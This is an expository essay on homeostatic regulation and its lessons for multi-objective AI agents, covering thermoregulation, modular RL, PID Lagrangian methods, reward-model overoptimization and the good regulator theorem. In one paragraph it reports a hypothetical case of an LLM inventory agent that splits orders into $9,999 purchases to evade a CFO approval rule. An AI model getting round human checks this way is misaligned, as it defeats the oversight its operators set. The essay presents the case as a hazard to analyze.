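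$$15 + 20\,(36.8 - T) = T - 12, \qquad T \approx 36.3$$

In a room at 32°C, the core settles at about 37.7°C. Without the loops, these temperatures would have been 27°C and 47°C. Neither loop contains a set point of 37°C, although someone who experimented on this body would conclude that it defends one. Shivering and sweating never overlap, because the core cannot be below 36.8°C and above 37.2°C at the same time.

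The temperatures at which the body settles are balance points, like the level of the leaking tank. Ramsay and Woods cite a 2010 model by Kanosue and colleagues that fits data from real animals without using a reference signal, error signal or coordinator. Other physiologists think the loops evolved piecemeal, each with its own control, which would explain why the system does not look like something an engineer would design. One drawback of the balance-point description is that the balance point alone reveals little about what the body is doing. A feverish person and an overheated one can have the same core temperature, but while the fever is rising, the feverish person conserves heat and the overheated one sheds it.

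These findings are also evidence against Sterling and Eyer's theory of allostasis, which placed a command center in the brain. But they mostly concern the control of a single variable. Even if independent loops control temperature, the brain could still coordinate different variables, as in Sterling's example of blood flow to working muscles. The loops also receive signals from elsewhere in the nervous system, so they are not fully independent.

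### Loops that work against each other

In 1961 Johansen exposed armadillos to air at −5°C, and they shivered so hard that their rectal temperature rose as much as 3°C above its level in comfortable surroundings. This puzzled Harold Hammel, who had introduced the adjustable set point. If a drop in core temperature triggers shivering, as it would trigger a thermostat, the shivering should stop once the drop is gone. In 1989 he and Mercer showed that the overheating lasted throughout a three-hour exposure. They also found that armadillos are about as sensitive to core temperature as other mammals, so the animals were not overheating simply because they failed to sense the heat.

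Mercer and Hammel suggested, among other explanations, that the cold had raised the set point. Ramsay and Woods prefer an explanation without a set point, in which cold sensors near the skin keep driving heat production whatever the core temperature is. The invented body behaves the same way if its shivering depends on skin temperature. If air at 12°C triggers 15 extra units of heat regardless of core temperature, the core settles at 37.4°C, warmer than in the room at 22°C, and the body sweats while it shivers. Ramsay and Woods think opposed responses like these could be occurring in armadillos, but the experiments they describe did not establish this. One test would be to check whether an overheated armadillo in the cold is also trying to lose heat. If its set point had risen, it would not be.

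David Goldstein compared a body whose regulatory systems oppose each other to an overheated apartment in early spring, with the furnace and the air conditioner both running. Both machines use energy and wear each other out, and the equivalent strain on a body is part of what McEwen called allostatic load. Ramsay and Woods see similar opposition in the overcorrections that can follow repeated doses of a drug.

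The conflict may not be visible in the core temperature. If the invented body's thresholds are swapped, so that it shivers below 37.2°C and sweats above 36.8°C, it still settles at exactly 37°C in the room at 22°C, but shivering now adds 4 units of heat and sweating removes 4, indefinitely. For artificial agents with several control loops, this suggests leaving a gap between opposing thresholds and monitoring the effectors as well as the regulated variable.

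### Agents with a module for each need

Reinforcement learning agents can also have separate controllers. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single neural network responsible for four needs with four networks responsible for one need each. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

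The agents moved one square at a time on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. They observed the nine squares around them and their own four internal levels. Every level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels fell. The single network received the usual homeostatic reward, based on all four deviations from the set points. In the modular agent, each network received a reward for its own need only and estimated the value of every possible move. The agent added up the four estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

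A learner usually has to try random actions at first to discover anything, and the single network did better the longer this phase lasted, up to the 10,000 steps tested. The modular agent needed almost no random actions to match or outperform the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also served as exploration for the others, so that while one network was pursuing food, for example, the others learned about places they would not have chosen.

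Halfway through each life, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, while the single-network agent's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this difference. The combined drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. A level stuck 15 units too high contributes $15^4 = 50{,}625$ to that sum. If another level is one unit short and the other two are on target, correcting the shortage lowers the drive only from $\sqrt{50{,}626}$ to 225, a reward of about 0.002. Without the stuck level, the same correction would earn 1. The modular agent's separate rewards avoid this problem because each depends on only one deviation. The 2022 experiment did not test a single network rewarded for the *sum* of four separate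 drives, which would have been a fairer comparison. In a follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues found that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew.

The modular agent only partly resembles the independent temperature loops. Sweat glands and muscles can act at the same time, so the body needs no rule for choosing between them. An agent that can make only one move at a time needs such a rule, and under Dulberg's rule it still maximizes a total. That total is an inexact forecast because each network learns as if it will choose all the later moves itself.

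Separate agents with separate effectors are more like the furnace and the air conditioner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer that uses two agents built on large language models. One manages inventory and tries to keep every product available, while the other manages cash and tries to keep as little money as possible tied up in stock. After some products sell out, the inventory agent orders enough for three months. The cash agent delays the orders, so the inventory agent marks them all as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and sometimes has too much stock and sometimes too little, even though both agents can meet their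 own targets.

Like the temperature loops, the two agents share a variable, in this case the stock level, but sharing it doesn't coordinate them. Each agent pushes the level as far as it can, in opposite directions, so no level satisfies both. With bounded objectives, the inventory agent might order only when stock falls below four weeks of sales, and the cash agent might intervene only when it rises above eight. Between those levels neither would act, so they would not conflict. Unlike a furnace, these agents can also invent new effectors, and in the example one of these defeats a human check.

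### Constraint weights as feedback controllers

In the agents so far, designers decide in advance how much each need counts. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts this during training. The agent maximizes its expected reward $J$ while keeping an expected cost $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. For the water-storing agent, the reward might come from full tanks and the cost from water drawn from the river. The usual method turns this into a single score with a changeable weight $\lambda$, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier:

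$$J - \lambda\,(J_C - d), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The weight sets how heavily the agent is penalized for each unit of river water it takes. After each round of training, the weight rises if the agent took more than the limit and falls if it took less, at a speed set by $K_I$. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that engineers already called this rule integral control, because the weight is a running total of past errors.

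A running total is slow to react. Suppose the pursuit of reward raises the cost by 10 units per round, and each unit of weight lowers it by 1, so a weight of 10 would keep the cost steady. If the cost starts at the limit, with a weight of zero and $K_I = 0.2$, it climbs to 22 units over the limit before the weight reaches 10. The weight then keeps rising because the cost is still over the limit. By the time the cost returns to the limit, in round 7, the weight is 20, twice the steady value. This drives the cost to 22 units below the limit, and the cycle repeats. The weight peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost, a lag that Stooke and colleagues also saw in real training runs.

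They added two terms from the standard industrial controller, known as PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost. The proportional term reacts to an excess at once and shrinks with it. In the example, $K_P = 0.5$ cuts the peak from 22 units to 13, and the cost then dips less than one unit below the limit. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows an improvement. The integral term is still necessary because a controller without it would need a lasting excess to keep the weight raised, just as Hammel's formula needs a lasting drop in temperature to keep metabolism raised.

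Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. With integral control alone, safety violations overshot the limit or oscillated in most environments. A larger $K_I$ suppressed the oscillations but made the weight jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of settings while keeping rewards high, and the derivative term removed remaining overshoot. Avoiding overshoot matters most when training on a real machine, where every violation of the limit can do damage.

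*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its outcomes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for ordinary multipliers.

A running total also causes problems when the agent cannot meet a constraint. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to avoid ever touching the ground, which was impossible. The weight on that constraint kept growing until learning broke down and performance collapsed, a problem engineers call windup. The paper's remedy was to normalize the weights to keep them bounded. In an agent with many bounded objectives, a single unreachable target can likewise outweigh all the others.

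The changing weights help training find a good compromise, and they can also be needed while the agent is running. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed that for some problems no fixed set of weights yields the right behavior. For example, a guard robot might have to spend at least 40% of its time at each of two posts. If one post has the higher weight, the robot stays there forever, and if the weights are equal, it has no reason to move. The solution is to keep updating the weights while the robot works and let it see them. The neglected post's weight then grows until the robot goes there, much as hunger builds up in an animal that has been looking for water. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trains robots on constraints alone, with automatically adjusted weights and no ordinary reward.

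PID multipliers are now a standard baseline, and work from 2026 has focused mostly on their weaknesses. *CSPO* (2026) notes that they reduce oscillation but add more settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) found that tuning is harder with several constraints, where only a narrow range of the settings tried kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. Each multiplier responds to its own constraint, but all of them act through the same policy, so a correction for one can disturb the others. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026), slow, regular changes in the environment could lock ordinary multipliers into a persistent oscillation. At a setting where this could happen, PID agents locked into the oscillation in only 2 of 50 runs, but PID recovered at most a quarter of the lost reward.

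Several newer methods change what the controller receives or how it computes the weight. *SPPID* (2026) adds a safeguard against windup for constraints that set a limit rather than an exact value. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) computes the weight that the current violation calls for, then updates the running total by the gap between the two instead of adding the raw violation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates each new weight by solving a small optimization problem with data from the current policy.

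### Keeping reward models within their useful range

Developers often train language models with reward models, which are networks or formulas that score text in place of human judges. If training pushes a score too high, the text gets worse, for example by becoming wordy. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used adjustable weights to stop each score at what they call its proxy point, beyond which it is no longer a good guide.

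Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, and scored its replies in two ways. One score measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgment. As each score rose, this average first improved and then declined. The best stopping point for each score depended on the other score, so they had to look for the best pair of values.

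Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its original behavior while holding both scores exactly at their proxy points. The weights could become negative, so training could push a score back down if it went too high. A variant that treated the proxy points as minimums let the intent score rise past its useful range and performed slightly worse. Both did better than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the exact version also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

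This experiment directly uses bounded objectives to train a language model, and the result supports having an "enough" level for each score. But it involved only one small model and two scores. The controller can hold a score at a chosen level, but finding the right levels, the proxy points, required repeated access to the measure that the scores were meant to replace. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method as a baseline, applying it to a single reward model built from a language model, and again had to find the proxy point by checking against a more trusted model.

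## Conflicts between regulated variables

Regulating several variables is difficult because most of a body's actions affect more than one of them. Sweating removes heat but uses up water and salt. Narrowing the blood vessels in the skin keeps heat in but makes it harder to hold blood pressure steady. Ramsay and Woods point out that a stress response can help the body meet a threat to one variable while setting off responses that compete over another.

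Laboratory experiments tend to hide such conflicts. Mrosovsky (1990), in *Rheostasis*, observed that in the typical study of homeostasis, researchers meet all of an animal's needs except one, then record how the animal compensates. Merino sheep in a laboratory seldom got hotter than 39.5°C and panted if they did, but Merinos loose in an Australian field often exceeded 40°C without panting.

### The eating paradox

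The psychologist Stephen Woods argued in *The Eating Paradox* (1991) that even eating creates a conflict between regulated variables. A meal supplies energy the body needs, but it also disrupts the blood with a sudden surge of glucose, fats and amino acids. The body limits the surge with insulin, some of which the pancreas releases before any nutrients arrive. If researchers cut the nerve that triggers this early release, the same meal raises blood glucose more than usual. Rats without the early release also eat much smaller meals.

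Woods thought this could explain why animals stop eating while food remains. Stomach size is rarely the limit, because animals readily eat a larger volume when an experimenter dilutes their food with bulk. Yet the longer an animal goes without food, the larger its next meal, until meal size levels off. Animals short of protein or water will not take in excess calories to get what they lack. Woods inferred that an animal can handle only a limited load of calories at one time. The plateau shows that something limits the meal, though it doesn't prove that the limit comes from the blood.

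An animal can end a meal before correcting its energy deficit because its energy reserves don't have to stay at a precise level. Woods contrasts the concentration of the body fluids, which has a narrow acceptable range, with human body fat, which seems to have a wide one. Spreading the correction over several meals keeps each disturbance of the blood small. This pattern is flexible, since animals eat larger meals when preparing to hibernate or migrate.

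### Water against heat

A camel in the desert can't burrow and can't always find shade, so it can actively cool itself only by evaporating water. Knut Schmidt-Nielsen and colleagues studied how camels deal with this in the Sahara and reported their measurements in *Body temperature of the camel and its relation to water economy* (1957). Schmidt-Nielsen's later lecture *Comparative Physiology of Desert Mammals* (1962) also gives the main numbers.

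When a camel drank every day, its temperature varied by only about 2°C. Without water, one camel went from 34.2°C in the morning to 40.7°C that evening. Letting its temperature rise saves the camel water in two ways. First, a 500-kilogram camel can store about 2,500 kilocalories of heat during the day and lose it to the cool night air. Sweating off that heat would take 4 to 5 liters of water. Second, a hotter body absorbs less heat from its surroundings. In Schmidt-Nielsen's example, the air is at 45°C, a man's skin is at 35°C and a hot camel's skin is at 40°C, so the temperature difference that drives heat into the body is half as large for the camel.

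The camel's temperature did not rise above 41°C, however long and severe the heat. The camel saves water by letting its temperature rise to that limit, then has to use water to prevent a further rise. It similarly limits water loss from its blood by losing more from the rest of its body. One camel lost 49 liters in eight days without drinking, about 17% of its weight. About 32 liters came from inside its cells and 16 from the fluid between them, but only slightly more than 1 liter came from its blood plasma. In dehydrated people, plasma volume falls about two and a half times as much as the total loss of water would suggest. The blood thickens, the heart can no longer move enough heat to the skin, and body temperature rises rapidly.

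Later work complicates this account. Bouâouda, Achâaban and colleagues (2014), in *Daily regulation of body temperature rhythm in the camel*, confirmed that camels reduce heat gain by letting their temperature vary. But they also found that camels alternate daily between letting their temperature follow the surroundings and holding it steady, and that dehydrated camels eat less, which plays a part in the process. *Living on the edge*, a study of wild Arabian oryx at two sites in Saudi Arabia, found larger temperature swings at the cooler, wetter site, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

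A wide swing in body temperature can also mean that regulation is failing. Prentice, Combrink and colleagues (2026), in *Biologging of body temperature in a desert ungulate reveals water use*, tracked 43 desert bighorn sheep in California during a drought. The eight animals whose deaths they could analyze had larger daily swings than the survivors because their temperatures fell lower. Each 0.1°C drop in the average daily minimum was associated with about an 81% higher risk of death, although eight deaths are too few for a precise estimate. The daily maximum had no significant association with death. The size of the swings alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a useful trade-off from failing regulation. In the camel, the temperature ceiling and the smaller swings when it gets water suggest that it is trading one variable for another.

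### Which variable gives way

In one of several experiments Mrosovsky describes that forced animals to choose between needs, Johnson and Cabanac gave rats a home at 25°C and put all their food in a compartment at −15°C, open for two hours a day. When the food was 2 meters away, the rats got enough to eat and stayed warm. They ate faster and sat on the base of their tails to keep their back feet off the cold floor, so their core temperature fell by less than half a degree. When the food was 16 meters away, these behaviors were no longer enough. The rats' core temperature was about 1°C lower than on the short trips, and they ate slightly less. A conflict between two needs may thus be partly due to a shortage of effectors, and giving an artificial agent another way to act may help more than refining how it weighs its objectives.

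Other animals also gave up some control of body temperature for food. Well-fed tegu lizards returned to a heat lamp when they had cooled to about 34°C, but after a day without food they stayed in the cold, where the food was, until they had cooled to about 32°C. Pigeons in air at 50°C or more kept their body temperature at about 42°C by pecking a key for cool air. When the experimenters reduced the birds' weight to 80% of normal and added a key for food, the birds at first neglected the cooling key and let their temperature rise to 43°C.

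An animal can't put off breathing for long. A male newt courts at the bottom of a pond but has to surface to breathe. Males with an unresponsive female came up about every four minutes instead of every three, and they surfaced very soon after an experimenter removed her.

These animals hold some variables steady and let others drift, but they have no fixed ranking. Which variables drift depends on how large each deficit is, what correcting it would require, and how much further the variable can move before it causes harm. Cannon's margin of safety makes this flexibility possible. Mrosovsky notes, for example, that systolic blood pressure can drop from 115 to 80 without depriving the tissues of oxygen. But he also admits that the experiments provide no general rule for predicting which need will take priority.

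### Whether animals compute a common currency

An animal that gives up a degree of warmth for a meal seems to be comparing warmth with food. Behavioral ecologists have two arguments that such comparisons need a common currency, a single scale on which to value every option. The first, associated with McFarland and Sibly (1975), is that different needs compete for the same muscles, so some shared measure of value probably determines which need gets them. The second, from McNamara and Houston (1986), is that explaining behavior by its effects on survival and reproduction requires comparing the costs and benefits of different actions in one unit, ultimately their contribution to fitness.

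Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, distinguishes a currency that describes the pattern in an animal's choices from one that helps produce them. McNamara and Houston's argument concerns only the first. An observer can describe consistent choices with a scale even if nothing in the animal corresponds to it, much as one can write an energy function for a leaking tank.

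Spurrett's example is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because a hormone released during egg laying stops its mouth from moving. The slug doesn't compare its offspring with a meal, though an observer might conclude that it values its offspring more.

The bottleneck argument comes closer to the mechanism, because something must settle which need controls the muscles. But a hormone that blocks one behavior can do this, and so can taking turns. In an experiment that Mrosovsky discusses, Brown and McFarland gave male rats access to both food and a female. Depriving the rats of food for up to 48 hours did not change how often or in what pattern they mated, and they ate in the intervals between mating. If the rats had continually compared hunger and sex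 on one scale, one would expect hunger to interrupt mating at some point. However, the hungrier rats had eaten for longer before they started mating, so they may no longer have been very hungry.

There is some evidence that animals compute a currency. Spurrett cites work by Shizgal and Conover on rats that chose between tasty food and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts, which is easier to explain if the brain converts both into one quantity. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure*, proposed that this quantity is pleasure. In experiments that Mrosovsky describes, people rated the pleasure of various combinations of room temperature and treadmill slope. When they could set either the temperature or the slope themselves, they chose roughly the combinations they had rated highest. This doesn't show that pleasure caused the choices.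 Spurrett also notes that many brain researchers now treat wanting and liking as separate processes, and think only wanting could make behavior consistent with a scale of values.

Consistent trade-offs therefore do not show that an animal computes a common currency. For the designer of an artificial agent, how the agent trades one objective against another may matter more than whether its code contains a total. An agent made of overrides and turn-taking could behave just like one that maximizes a score, and it would then be no safer for lacking the score. Making the agent's choices inconsistent also has a drawback, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep swapping them in a circle, giving up some resource each time.

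### Rules for combining objectives

Suppose two variables, A and B, are each 10 units short of their targets, and the agent has five units of effort. One unit of effort restores 2 units of A or 1 unit of B. If the agent can spend only whole units of effort, common rules give these results:

| Rule | Effort on A | Effort on B | Shortfalls left (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest plain sum | 5 | 0 | (0, 10) |
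| Smallest sum of squares | 3 | 2 | (4, 8) |
| Smallest worst shortfall (maximin) | 2 | 3 | (6, 7) |
| Strict priority for A | 5 | 0 | (0, 10) |
| Strict priority for B | 0 | 5 | (10, 5) |
| Threshold: neither shortfall above 7 | 2 | 3 | (6, 7) |

Optimizing the plain sum produces the most total improvement for the effort but does nothing for B. With weights, the agent still puts all its effort into one variable, choosing A when B's weight is below 2 and B when it is above 2. If the sum uses raw quantities instead of shortfalls, a surplus of A can even compensate for losing B entirely.

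Squaring the shortfalls protects against large ones by creating diminishing returns. The first unit of effort on A lowers the sum by 36, but the fourth would lower it by only 12, less than a unit spent on B. The drive function with exponents 4 and 2 penalizes large shortfalls more heavily and would leave A 6 units short and B 7. One enormous shortfall can still keep the agent from reducing the others, as with the internal level that Dulberg and colleagues fixed at 20. If B were 100 units short, the agent would spend all its effort on B and barely improve it, leaving A 10 units short when it could have fixed A.

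Maximin ranks actions only by how they leave the worst-off variable. This prevents the agent from sacrificing one objective for the others, but it also ignores even very easy improvements elsewhere. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas) points out that with dozens of objectives, almost every action makes at least one of them worse, so an agent using maximin would usually do nothing.

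A soft maximin rule gives extra weight to the worst shortfall without ignoring the others. One version minimizes

$$\sum_i e^{\,c\,s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the shortfall in variable $i$ and $c$ sets how strongly the largest one dominates. With $c = 1$, the agent in the example ends at (6, 7), like maximin. With $c = 0.1$ it ends at (2, 9), and with $c = 0.01$ at (0, 10), like the plain sum. The rule's protection therefore depends on a number that is easy to get wrong, and large shortfalls can still take over, as they do with squares.

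Strict priority fully protects the top variable. Mrosovsky dismissed it for animals because, if water ranked first, a starving animal that was slightly thirsty would look for water instead of food. Random disturbances would rarely leave the top variable exactly on target, so an agent might never attend to the others. Strict priority also limits the common-currency argument. The choices it produces are consistent, but if both variables can vary continuously, no single number can represent those choices, because no amount of the lower variable makes up for even a tiny loss of the higher one.

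Thresholds soften this by giving a variable priority only until it is good enough, and the camel's 41°C ceiling works in a similar way. Thresholds protect a minimum for each variable, provided the minimums are achievable together. If the limit in the example were 6 instead of 7, the agent could not keep both variables within it. A rule that only counted the limits met would then rank (6, 7) and (0, 10) equally, although the first misses a limit by 1 and the second misses the same limit by 4.

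Rules that favor the variable with the greatest need can also make an agent switch constantly once its needs are about equal, which is wasteful if food and water are far apart. Mice avoid this partly by eating faster at the start of a meal, as if the first bites made them hungrier. The rats with the distant food took fewer, longer meals. A designer could get a similar effect by penalizing each switch or by having the agent account for travel when it plans.

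### What scales and weights hide

Every rule in the table except the strict priority rules depends on the units of measurement. If a designer recorded B in tenths of a unit, its shortfall would be 100 instead of 10, and a unit of effort would restore 10. Both the plain sum and the sum of squares would then direct all the effort to B and leave (10, 5) in the original units, even though A and B themselves had not changed. Dividing each shortfall by the variable's acceptable range removes this dependence, but the designer must then decide how much deviation is acceptable, which is a value judgment.

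Some rules also need a meaningful zero. Smith and colleagues tested a function that treats gains and losses differently:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\ln(cx+1) & \text{if } x > 0\\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{if } x \le 0\end{cases}$$

The agent sums $f$ over its objectives. With $c = 1$, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a gain of 100 only as 4.6. Returns diminish, but further gains always add something, so there is no "enough" level. A gain of about 0.11 offsets a loss of 0.1, but offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of more than 190 million. Moving the zero by three units could therefore turn an acceptable side effect into one that almost no gain could offset.

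Another of their functions avoids part of this problem. It counts task performance linearly and subtracts the square of any deviation from a safety target. Only the safety target needs a natural zero, such as no damage or an ideal temperature. The relative scale still matters, because a performance gain of 100 offsets a deviation of 10. Since performance has no upper limit, a large enough gain can offset any deviation.

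### Concave rules in trained agents

Rules with diminishing returns are concave: their curves flatten as an objective improves. Smith and colleagues tested several such rules in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to do a task without causing side effects such as dropping bottles or leaving doors open. Each agent received one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects. They also repeated the tests with each reward multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. Agents using a function with logarithmic gains and exponential losses learned faster than those using the previous best method, which set a threshold for safety. This is encouraging for concave rules, but faster learning does not necessarily mean safer behavior, and a body regulates far more than two variables.

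Smith and colleagues applied their functions to the agent's estimate of its average future reward for each objective, which weakens the method's protection against rare disasters. With the squared penalty, a 10% chance of losing 50 points is treated the same as a certain loss of 5, for a penalty of 25. Squaring each possible outcome before averaging would give $0.1 \times 50^2 = 250$. A designer who cares about rare, severe shortfalls therefore has to apply the concave function before averaging.

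Developers face the same choice when they train a language model on several scores, such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. In a GPT-2 experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues got better results by setting limits on each score than by using a fixed weighted sum. Many current training methods generate a group of answers to the same prompt and normalize their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the spread. If developers normalize each score separately before adding them, safety shortfalls of 1 and 2 look the same as shortfalls of 9 and 10, because only the differences within the group remain. If they instead square the shortfalls, add them across objectives and then normalize the total, large shortfalls keep their greater weight relative to the other objectives.

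## Anticipation and its errors

The rules for combining objectives deal with existing shortfalls, but bodies often act before a shortfall occurs. In this process, called feedforward, a signal that normally precedes a disturbance triggers the response before the regulated variable changes. Acting early avoids the trade-off between speed and stability that limits a delayed feedback loop. But a regulator that relies on prediction can prepare for a disturbance that never comes or fail to prepare for one that does.

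### Insulin before a meal and heat before a chill

The insulin that the pancreas releases before a meal is partly a learned response. Ramsay and Woods (2026), in *Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation*, explain how experimenters can isolate the learned part. Once an animal has learned that a signal comes before food, the signal alone triggers insulin, which adds to the insulin released when the food arrives. If the animal gets a meal without the signal, its blood glucose can climb too high, even though the reflexes that respond to glucose still work. If it gets the signal but no meal, its glucose can fall too low.

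Blood glucose tends to dip shortly before an animal eats. Early insulin also casts doubt on the common interpretation that this dip prompts the meal, as in a negative feedback loop. Ramsay and Woods pointed out in 2014 that the dip could instead be preparation for a meal the animal already expects. Because the dip precedes the meal in both cases, a record of glucose levels and mealtimes cannot show which explanation is right.

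Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave the example of a cow regulating its temperature. When the cow's blood cools, a center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because sensors in the skin have already detected the cold. The reflex that responds to cooled blood is only a reserve. Conant and Ashby called such error correction primitive and inferior. A regulator that detects a disturbance only through its effects has to let some of the effect through, whereas one that detects the cause could in principle cancel the effect completely. The cow's response is not perfect either, since a perfect one would have left its temperature unchanged.

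Some feedforward responses are innate. For example, chemical changes in working muscles start the body's cooling before exercise has warmed it. Other responses depend on experience. Ramsay and Woods discuss a recent study in which mice repeatedly spent time in one environment at 21°C and in another at 4°C. When the experimenters later set the cold environment to 21°C, the mice still produced extra heat there, and their body temperature rose. Artificially reactivating the mice's memory of the cold had similar effects.

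Ramsay and Woods suspect that researchers often overlook this kind of learning. The learned response and the reflex use the same effectors, and the effects of the two add up. If the experimenters had only exposed mice to cold repeatedly, they would probably have attributed the growing heat production to a stronger reflex.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

Feedforward needs a cue that reliably comes before the disturbance, a model (innate or learned) of what the cue means, and a response of the right size. The invented body from the discussion of feedback loops shows how much each matters. Without regulation, that body would stay 15°C warmer than the air. It shivers when its temperature is below 36.8°C and sweats when it is above 37.2°C.

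Now suppose that a cue for cold air switches on a fixed amount of extra heat. In a room at 12°C, the body needs exactly 10 extra units to stay at 37°C. The table gives the temperature at which it settles:

| Air | Extra heat | Prediction alone | Prediction, shivering and sweating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 0 | 27°C | 36.3°C |
| 12°C | 5 | 32°C | 36.6°C |
| 12°C | 10 | 37°C | 37.0°C |
| 12°C | 15 | 42°C | 37.4°C |
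| 22°C (false alarm) | 10 | 47°C | 37.7°C |

With prediction alone, each misjudged unit of heat changes the body's temperature by 1°C, so five units too many would kill the animal. With the feedback loops in place, the same five-unit error changes it by only 0.4°C. The loops also make the prediction much easier to get right. Feedback alone leaves the body 0.7°C too cold, so any extra heat below 20 units brings it closer to the right temperature.

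False alarms also limit the value of prediction. The 10 extra units remove an error of 0.7°C when cold follows the cue and create one of the same size when it doesn't, so the prediction reduces the average error only if cold follows the cue more than half the time. If overheating were more dangerous than cooling, the cue would have to be more reliable than that.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

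Conant and Ashby are best known for their claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their setup, an event $S$ occurs in the system, the regulator responds with an event $R$, and the two together determine an outcome, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. For a thermostat, $S$ might be the weather, $R$ the heating and $Z$ the temperature of the room. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

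$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes spread out. By the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy always gives the same response $R$ to the same event $S$, so $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$.

The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely events. For two of them, the regulator always brings about outcome 1. For the third, it tosses a coin between a response that leads to outcome 1 and a response that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the first response instead, the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator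 can therefore randomize only between responses with the same outcome, and the simplest one doesn't randomize at all.

This result is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a more complicated regulator could be just as successful without being a model. The function $h$ can also be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens may qualify as a model. In the standard reading of the setup, the regulator sees $S$ directly, so it has nothing to predict. Low entropy also does not mean a good outcome. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as an excellent regulator. In the comments on John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), one commenter describes a regulator that could sometimes clear the streets of garbage but does nothing, because streets always full of garbage have lower entropy.

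Wentworth's repaired version comes closer to the usual meaning of a model. The regulator makes an observation, stores some information from it, and later receives a second input that determines which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the regulator must store everything its observation revealed about the system to act optimally on all of them. An agent regulating many variables in a changing world is in a similar position, since it does not know in advance which need will be urgent.

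In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but they had to change what it means to have a model. They mark some combinations of the agent's state and its environment's state as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if some group of acceptable combinations is closed, meaning that the agent and its environment never leave it once they are inside. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the closed group. Virgo and colleagues showed that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after the agent acts and senses something, its new belief includes every state of the environment that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the sensation.

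By this standard, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so its belief is always that the door is in some condition from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They emphasize that the observer chooses the interpretation, and they don't think their theorem means engineers must begin by building a model.

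Keramati and Gutkin cited Conant and Ashby's theorem as a reason animals must learn a model of their environment to regulate themselves. Neither that theorem nor the version by Virgo and colleagues shows that an animal or agent has to predict disturbances, because a simple feedback loop can satisfy both. Evidence for learned prediction therefore has to come from experiments.

### Learned tolerance to ethanol

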